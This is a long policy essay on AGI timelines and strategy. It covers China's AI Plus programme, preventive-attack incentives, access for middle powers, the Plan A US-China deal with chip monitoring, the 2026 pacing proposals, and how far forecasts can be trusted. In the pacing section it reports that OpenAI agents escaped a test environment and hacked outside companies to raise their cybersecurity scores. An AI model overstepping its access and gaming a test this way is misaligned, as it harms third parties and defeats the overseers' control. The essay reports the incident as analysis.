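China has a national programme for AI adoption called AI Plus. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

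China's national planning agency has announced that the overall penetration rate of AI in key industries has already passed 80%, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China's 2027 target is for smart devices and agents rather than AI in general, so this figure does not mean that China has met the target early. Use could also be shallow despite the high rate, if a factory with one chatbot counts the same as a factory run largely by AI.

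A factory in Nanjing illustrates deep adoption. The telecommunications company ZTE uses more than 80 AI agents there to decide which box goes where on the production line and when. At night, one of them moves the next day's materials closer to the line. The distance travelled each month to collect materials fell from more than 400 kilometres to about 160, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). As a state news agency, Xinhua has reason to choose successes, though the report also mentions experts' doubts about reliable returns and the effect on jobs.

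AI Plus makes sense if AGI is ten or twenty years away, because China benefits from using present AI in the meantime. It could also work well if the United States builds AGI in 2028 and China copies it soon afterwards, since Chinese firms would already be used to working with agents. The programme does worst if AGI comes early and is hard to copy. Besides promoting adoption, though, it calls for better chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs, all of which China would need to build AGI itself.

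### Do China's leaders expect AGI soon?

In 2025, specialists disagreed about whether China was racing to build AGI. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that Beijing's strategy served long-term development goals. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* called AGI a top priority in the Communist Party's technology planning. The disagreement is partly due to translation. Official documents often use the Chinese term for AGI to mean something closer to "general-purpose AI", as the newsletter High Capacity explains, so a city that promises to support it may only be promising more chips and data.

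The national plan for 2026 to 2030 says China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But the mention is less than half a sentence in about 140 pages and sets no date. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would probably have written more, at least if it was willing to do so publicly.

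Chinese laboratories are more openly ambitious. Thompson reports that a leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improving AI more than most people think. But many Chinese researchers expect a slower route than Americans do. Zilan Qian argues in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that they tend to imagine human-level intelligence emerging through robots that learn from the physical world, which suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

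Chinese leaders' language about AI changed during 2026. In January, President Xi Jinping called AI "epoch-making" but grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology. In July he spoke publicly of "loss of control" over AI. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, wrote that this was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but that it was unclear whether he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. In mid-November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

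This is good evidence that China's leaders take very powerful AI more seriously than they did in 2025, but weak evidence about when they expect it, because someone can fear an intelligence explosion without expecting one by 2031. China's emphasis on adoption is also inconclusive. A country might spread existing AI because it thinks AGI is distant or because it has too few chips to race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to both constraints and government policy. Sullivan and Feldman also warn that China could race in secret. American planners can reasonably conclude that the Chinese government has probably not been racing so far, but they should not base irreversible decisions on that.

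### When a rival might strike first

A country that expects to lose the race to AGI permanently has a reason to sabotage the leader. Suppose a rival thinks an attack would have a 40% chance of stopping the leader and would provoke retaliation that does 20 units of harm. If coming second means permanent weakness, a loss of 100, the attack's expected benefit is 40, which exceeds the harm from retaliation. If the leader's advantage would last only a few years and the rival would lose 15, the expected benefit is only 6. A distant AGI date similarly weakens the incentive to attack. If the rival has a 70% chance of catching up peacefully by then, the expected benefit falls from 40 to 12. The leader would also have years to rebuild whatever the attack destroyed.

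Leaders' beliefs about when AGI will arrive matter more here than the actual dates. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that a false belief that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon could provoke an attack as easily as a true one. Some American officials hold strong beliefs of this kind. Sheehan reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would be "all over" if China won, and adds that nuclear security specialists find this hard to accept.

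James Fearon explains why in the same volume. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, the defender can use decoys, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. A nuclear-armed country that came second in the race to AGI could therefore still be very hard to conquer or coerce. If leaders accepted this, they would have less reason to race or to attack. Fearon worries more about AGI helping small groups make biological weapons.

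*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper by Burdette and Demelash, finds that the overall probability of war is low, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, according to its abstract. The risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth, rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI. The newsletter's author concludes that teaching politicians about AGI could make an attack more likely.

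RAND's exercises support the same conclusion. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported that participants who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had.

A later arrival of AGI wouldn't necessarily make the world safer. In the 2025 volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows what rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely in a race that each side thinks it must win. A longer wait gives countries more time to misjudge each other,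 but also to build defences and find out what the other side is doing.

Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang propose that countries deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, an approach known as "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects this in favour of restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition instead of winning the race. Their advice suits uncertain timelines better than MAIM does, because a well-protected data centre or a backup communications network is useful whenever AGI arrives. To make MAIM work, a country must be able to tell when a rival is close, and a mistake could start a war.

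### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries can't race to the frontier. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in large clusters in May 2025, and China had about 15%. Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and other middle powers can buy access to foreign AI and bargain over the terms, or spend a decade building more of their own. Segal warns that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up.

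If AGI arrives within five years, bargaining for access has to come first. A European government could seek contracts that guarantee its hospitals and security services a share of computing power, even during a shortage, and give its experts early access to test new models. It should do so soon, because an AI company that is close to AGI may prefer to keep its chips for its own research. A company or its government might still break these contracts in a crisis. Downloadable models are a useful backup because nobody can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. Many of the best are Chinese, but in 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on its most advanced models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A country that wants this backup should therefore keep its own copies and the machines to run them.

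Europe has bargaining power through companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. A speaker at an event held by the CFR, an American foreign policy institute, advised European leaders to give up on total independence and build on such companies. But refusing to sell the machines, like any equipment control, would take years to affect AI, so the threat is stronger if AGI arrives in 2035 than in 2028. By 2045, other countries may have learned to make the machines themselves. ASML also depends on American parts, which limits how far Europe could use it against the United States.

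Medium timelines make building capacity more attractive. Brookings argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI, but have a realistic chance in AI for factories and robots, where they already have machines, skilled firms and data. That work would be valuable even if AGI never came. The EU's planned AI gigafactories could help by providing computing power under European control.

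The case for building a frontier model depends much more on when AGI arrives. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, has estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years, more than ten times the gigafactory budget. Each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion, so waiting two years would nearly double the price. A project that began in 2027 would finish in 2031, too late if the shortest timelines are right. If AGI were still decades away, the members would have to keep paying for new models to stay at the frontier. The project makes most sense if AGI arrives in the early or middle 2030s and the United States is likely to restrict access.

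In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They want the president of the European Commission to commission a report on preparing for AGI, ideally to be finished within six months and to carry the same authority as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A six-month wait would matter little if AGI arrives in 2040, but if it arrives in 2028, Europe should negotiate for access while the report is being written.

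## Agreements that would change the date itself

Governments can delay AGI as well as prepare for it, so every forecast of its arrival includes a guess about what they will do. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumes that nobody will deliberately slow development by much.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 if nobody restrains its development, and a 5% chance under an effective international agreement. A forecaster who gives such an agreement a 10% chance will put the probability of AGI by that date at 72.5%, while one who gives it a 50% chance will put it at 42.5%. Two real forecasters could differ by this much solely because they disagree about how likely an agreement is.

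A labour ministry with no say in the negotiations should plan around the overall probability. The negotiators need the 80% figure, because that is the risk if they fail. If they relied on the lower one because they expected to succeed, they might try less hard and make an agreement less likely.

### A deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. If the two governments did nothing, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the post announcing the scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026, *AI 2040*). The scenario (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*) is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it is also an attempt to predict what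 would follow if governments took its advice.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Its main steps are these:

1. The two countries declare their AI chips and halt new training runs, while companies go on serving customers with existing models.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
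3. Companies publish their research methods, though not their models' parameters. Dozens of companies around the world can then catch up, and everyone can see if one of them is doing something dangerous.
4. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a limit on ability, which both countries raise at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.
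6. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, they go on to superintelligence.

Each country also builds its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If either side breaks the deal, both lose their machines. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Change would still feel fast under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

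### Keeping track of the chips

The plan relies on chips because they are easier to find than software. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries close to one of them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through sales records, and the authors expect them to locate about 98.5% of all the chips.

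Monitoring equipment in each data centre would then show what the chips were doing. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on this equipment, says it would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo puts the first set of hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at 0.1% to 1%. A one-gigawatt campus costing $41 billion would therefore cost an extra $41 million to $410 million.

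On the CSIS count for the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would be about 69,000 of China's chips, more than two thirds of the number in the largest American training run of the time. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to trace, since there is no accurate sales record of where they went. The paper argues that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level and could not keep up with open projects. This is one reason it opposes an indefinite slowdown.

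### What the plan assumes

Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country acts as it probably would. China is supposed to agree because it shares some of America's fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Its authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it did happen.

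Plan A also assumes that superintelligence is close and dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, takes it seriously but says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a mostly admiring unofficial guide, regrets that the plan includes so little about what to do if AI improves more slowly than expected.

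Faster progress is now the more pressing problem. In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which left a new president in 2029 very little time to make a deal. Since November, the whole group has expected it in 2027. A deal in 2029 might then have to stop AI research that was already fully automated.

The plan's most serious weakness may be that if the deal collapses, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could be much faster. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that computing power keeps growing while the deal holds software back, increasing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would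 be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it broke down in 2040. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

The threat of mutual destruction is supposed to prevent cheating, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own and might still be behind, because the Americans could copy their new methods and models elsewhere first. By then robots and chip factories would be targets too, so carrying out the threat would wreck most of both economies. A president who hesitated for even a few days might act too late.

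Davidson suggests holding back hardware instead and letting software improve slowly. If that proved a mistake, governments could build more data centres, but they would find it very hard to demolish ones they no longer wanted. The drawback is that extra computing power lets companies use large models whose written reasoning people can follow, and getting the same ability from better software may mean losing that readable reasoning. Davidson thinks either approach could be safer and leans towards starting with software. The argument for keeping the option to build later is persuasive, provided that inspectors can detect software improvements, which are much easier to hide than a building.

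Others would rather stop altogether. The authors call this Plan S and have some sympathy for it, but think even a well-run version could collapse within about a decade and start another race. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts Plan A would work as written, but hopes that trying it would produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to stop.

### How long treaties take

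Past arms-control treaties give a rough idea of how long a binding agreement would take. The last three columns show the chance that an agreement would be in force before AGI if talks began today and it took as long as each treaty did, using the constant hazard rate from the earlier examples.

| Treaty | From first talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | Median AGI in 1.5 years | Median AGI in 5 years | Median AGI in 20 years |
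|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | 10% | 50% | 84% |
| SALT I (1972) | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | 26% | 67% | 90% |
| INF (1987) | 6 years | 6 months | 5% | 41% | 80% |
| START I (1991) | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | Under 1% | 18% | 65% |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | 10 months | 45% | 79% | 94% |

New START was quick partly because its negotiators could adapt the inspection rules of START I, and no comparable rules exist for AI chips. START I took so long to come into force because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. Slow talks can also reflect a lack of will more than technical difficulty, and leaders frightened enough might move much faster.

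After almost five years of on-and-off talks on a nuclear test ban, negotiators in Moscow took ten days in July 1963 to settle the final text. They did it by leaving out underground tests, which each side would have found hard to detect without inspectors on the other's territory. An early AI agreement could likewise cover only what each country can already see, such as the construction of very large data centres, and leave research methods for later.

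Engineers could develop the monitoring equipment while diplomats negotiated. If they began in January 2027, it would be ready between the start of 2028 and the start of 2029. That is early enough for the deal in Plan A, but too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. Because the work is cheap and every version of a deal would require it, it makes sense to start before anyone has agreed to negotiate.

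### Restraint without a treaty

Countries can also restrain themselves in parallel without signing anything. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Such promises can be made quickly because they skip verification, which also makes them easy to break. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb ever built the next month.

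Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. According to the AI Futures Project, the government could already require American companies to slow down, and the rules would take little time to set up. One option is to cap research at, for instance, 20% of a company's computing power, leaving the other 80% to serve customers. A company that now uses 60% for research would have to cut its research computing to a third of the current level. Under the formula Cotra used, its research output would then fall by about 42% if the amount of labour stayed the same.

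A country that slows down alone uses up its lead. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and Asia Society estimated only two or three months. Both leads are much shorter than the 21 months New START took. Kokotajlo expects a slowdown to shrink the lead less than this suggests, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress and would slow down too. That is plausible while they are copying, but less so as they approach the frontier.

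During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, but officials who already know each other could negotiate faster later.

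### The calls for pacing in 2026

Pressure for a slowdown also came from inside AI companies. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

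A week later, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The employees wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a slowdown now, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive could sign it.

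The White House preferred self-regulation. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

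Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slower pace earlier that month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits.

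Anthropic also took two steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

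### Why six weeks may gain only two or three days

Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they have and use what they learn in the run that starts in January.

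How far the pause pushes back the date depends on how much the next model would speed up research. Suppose researchers make one unit of progress a day with today's models and would make 1.06 units with the next one. If that model arrives 42 days late, they lose about 2.5 units, which they can make up in 2.4 days once they have it. If the next model would make them 50% faster, the same delay would set them back two weeks. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed than this calculation, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the delay.

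The value of the pause also depends on what Anthropic does with the time. It wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model pursues the goals its developers intend. If better security stops a rival from stealing the model, the pause will have been worth more than two or three days of extra time.

A waiting period delays the date more because it applies again with every new model. The table gives estimates of how long it would delay three milestones if companies complied throughout.

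| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for the first two milestones) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians. The last comes from Gould and Bostock (2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its estimates are not independent of Lifland's. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. A law that covered only large jumps in ability might cause a shorter delay, since a company could advance in small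 steps.

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would not gain that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate with China. The underlying disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei's measures could be enough if it takes a few more months of careful work, but if it takes many years, no American lead is long enough and only an international agreement would help.

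### Who would pay for a delay

The usual objection is that rivals gain. Obeying a binding national rule doesn't put a company behind its domestic rivals, because they must obey it too. The rule doesn't bind China, so Amodei combines it with export controls and talks. Plan A would go further in China's favour by publishing American methods and letting China nearly catch up in computing power. Davidson thinks this could leave China dominant if the deal broke down, but he still expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

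Limits can also protect the companies that are already ahead, since compliance is harder for small laboratories and a general freeze would preserve today's ranking. But a delay that applies only to models more capable than any before them slows the leader most, and Plan A's open research is meant to let others catch up. Plan A predicts that the leading companies will oppose it for this reason.

Delaying superintelligence would also postpone its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 200 million more deaths, or roughly 2.4% of everyone now alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. Kokotajlo, who thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under current conditions,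 would easily accept that trade, but someone who puts the whole risk at 1% would not. The delay would lead to fewer deaths under Plan A, because in that scenario AI cures many diseases in the 2030s, before superintelligence.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists another objection, that an early delay achieves little if safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives. This resembles Ord's case for leaving direct safety work until late. But the objection concerns when to slow down, and it supports a long pause once AI reaches the level of human experts, as in Plan A.

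### Urgency and the will to negotiate

Leaders have the most reason to slow down when timelines are short, but they also have the least time to arrange it. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who thinks a takeover is possible within a year, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. None of the treaties in the table was ready within a year. A country that expects to win within a year also gives up more by signing than one that expects a long contest. A country that expects to lose may consider sabotage instead of talks.

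If AGI is twenty years away, governments have time for even the slowest of these treaties. They may also find equal limits easier to accept, since neither side knows who will be ahead by then. But the drawbacks of restraint begin at once, and few politicians will slow a growing industry to avoid a danger they expect in 2046. An early agreement might also end before it was needed. START I and New START were in force for a total of about thirty-one years between 1994 and 2026, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years after it took effect.

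A government that expects AGI to arrive late can therefore reasonably refuse to limit AI now and still pay for the monitoring equipment. If it changes its mind in 2035, it will need an agreement quickly, and it can start with devices that engineers have already tested.

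## How reliable the forecasts are and how plans can be revised

A government that delays restrictions on AI until it revises its estimate of when AGI will arrive needs a way to tell when a revision is justified. It can't simply follow the latest forecast, because forecasters have a mixed record on AI and often revise their dates.

### The track record so far

AGI has not arrived, and some forecasts of its date have already failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. They found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", in a phrase Sarma and colleagues quote. More than a third of the predictions put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, which is near enough to seem important but too far off to check soon. Most were informal and had vague targets, so the study is better evidence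 against experts' hunches than against forecasts that extend a measured trend.

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a two-year test of how well people could predict AI's results on several benchmarks. AI experts underestimated progress, and so did superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other subjects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the professional forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by mid-2022, but the actual best was 50%. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus came closest. By the second year machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

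Later forecasts were too high on some measures and too low on others. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to reach 88% by the end of that year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half the revenue those companies actually earned. Lifland and Kokotajlo found a similar pattern in their own scenario, which was too high on SWE-bench and slightly too low on OpenAI's revenue.

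In 2026 progress was faster than forecasters expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentile estimates for that task length were 15 and 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours on the same measure, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person a working week. That is at the top of Cotra's range, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

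A wider range of dates is a better response to errors like these than always moving the date a year earlier, which can't correct for them.

### Why skill at one-year questions may not carry over

Someone who forecasts fifty test scores a year soon learns whether their forecasts are usually too high or too low. AGI forecasters can't learn this way because AGI will arrive only once. Even if it hasn't arrived by a given date, that will reveal little about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 20%. If it has not arrived by then, the first will have given that outcome a 30% chance and the second 80%, so the evidence will favour the second by less than three to one.

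A small error in the assumed rate of progress also makes a forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but models released since 2024 have doubled it about every three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 5.6 doublings. Models would reach that length in about July 2028 at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or in about March 2030 at seven months. A one-year forecast of task length that used the wrong rate would be off by a factor of three, but the forecaster would find out within the year.

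AGI forecasters also have to guess how much ability is enough. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an automated coder in April 2026, from reliably completing three-year tasks to reliably completing one-year tasks, because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that perhaps no finite task length would be enough.

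It is also unclear whose judgement to trust. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, and superforecasters know less about AI. Steinhardt's test suggests that knowledge of the field helps people predict benchmark scores a year ahead, but nobody has comparable evidence for predictions about AGI.

### One forecaster's changes of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo has published the revisions to his AGI forecast in unusual detail. Sarma and colleagues describe a move from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Part of that change arises because 2027 was the most likely year in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, while 2030 was Kokotajlo's median. His most likely year had moved only from 2027 to 2028.

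He then moved his forecasts earlier three times. At the end of 2025, his median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 the following April and to November 2027 in August. In November, after METR's report, he and his colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

In August Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. That range includes all the medians he had given since December, so someone who planned for the whole range would have had to change their plans less than someone who followed the median. The November revision was a bigger surprise, because his August model had given almost no chance to the speedup that METR's findings implied.

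Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 matters for measures that take between one and four years, such as Illinois's audits of AI developers, which start in 2028. Sarma and colleagues say that the difference has little practical importance for decision-makers, which is true for longer projects such as a transmission line.

| Plan | When the forecast moved from 2027 to 2030 | When it moved back to 2027 |
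|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft (months) | Continue, and add slower improvements | Make the quickest improvements at once |
| Retraining engineers as safety researchers (three years) | Start | Finish if it has begun, but be wary of starting another |
| Doctoral places (five years) | Little change, as students graduate after 2030 | Little change, as the places were already meant for later dates |
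| Transmission line (four to eight years) | No change | No change |

Suppose a ministry began the retraining programme in January 2026. The programme costs 10 a year for three years and is worth 100 if it finishes before AGI arrives, so it was worth starting if its chance of finishing in time was above 30%. A year later the ministry has spent 10 and has 20 left to pay, so it should continue if the chance is above 20%. If the new forecast puts the chance at 25%, the ministry should finish the programme even though it would not start the same one today.

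Now suppose the ministry cancels the programme in January 2027, then restarts it a year later after the forecast moves later again. If the first trainees have left, the one-year interruption delays completion by two years, from January 2029 to January 2031, and raises the cost from 30 to 40. A ministry that changes its plans every time a prominent forecaster changes a forecast could spend money for years without finishing anything.

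### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. The industry gradually came to use this observation, known as Moore's law, as a schedule.

A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, materials and design software, which different firms have to start developing years in advance. A firm that has its part ready too early earns nothing from it until the others catch up. In 1994 the American industry association published a roadmap with Moore's law as its baseline, so every supplier knew what the others were aiming for and when. Chip makers also knew that they would lose customers if they fell behind that pace. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Technical obstacles could still delay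 new chips, though. Intel had planned to make its 10-nanometre chips by about 2016 but did not produce them in volume until 2019.

Forecasts of AGI may have a similar effect. Investors who expect it in 2028 pay for data centres that make that date more likely, and engineers leave other jobs to work on it. The effect is probably stronger for chips and power than for research ideas, because nobody can write a roadmap for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

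A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If a prediction of AGI in 2027 frightens governments into slowing development, AGI will arrive later and the forecast will look wrong, even if it was right about the technology. The AI Futures Project assumes no slowdown in its forecasts, so nobody could fairly score its dates if one happened. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing separate dates with and without a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts like these because they show officials how much difference a policy might make.

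### Are the forecasts a sales pitch?

AI companies have a financial interest in convincing people that AGI is near. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that their leaders' promises attract investment and make regulation look obsolete. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" can keep attracting money for much longer because it concerns a transformation too vague and distant to check now. The paper also argues that deep hype helps private companies present themselves as the rightful guides of humanity's technological future.

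A company might have reason to exaggerate, but that does not show that a particular forecast is wrong. Exaggeration is also a more plausible explanation for distant promises than for recent ones, since anyone can check by the end of 2027 whether AI has replaced the best human researchers. Short timelines are also used to argue for regulation. Dario Amodei cited them when he opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and later when he proposed a federal law, although rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead.

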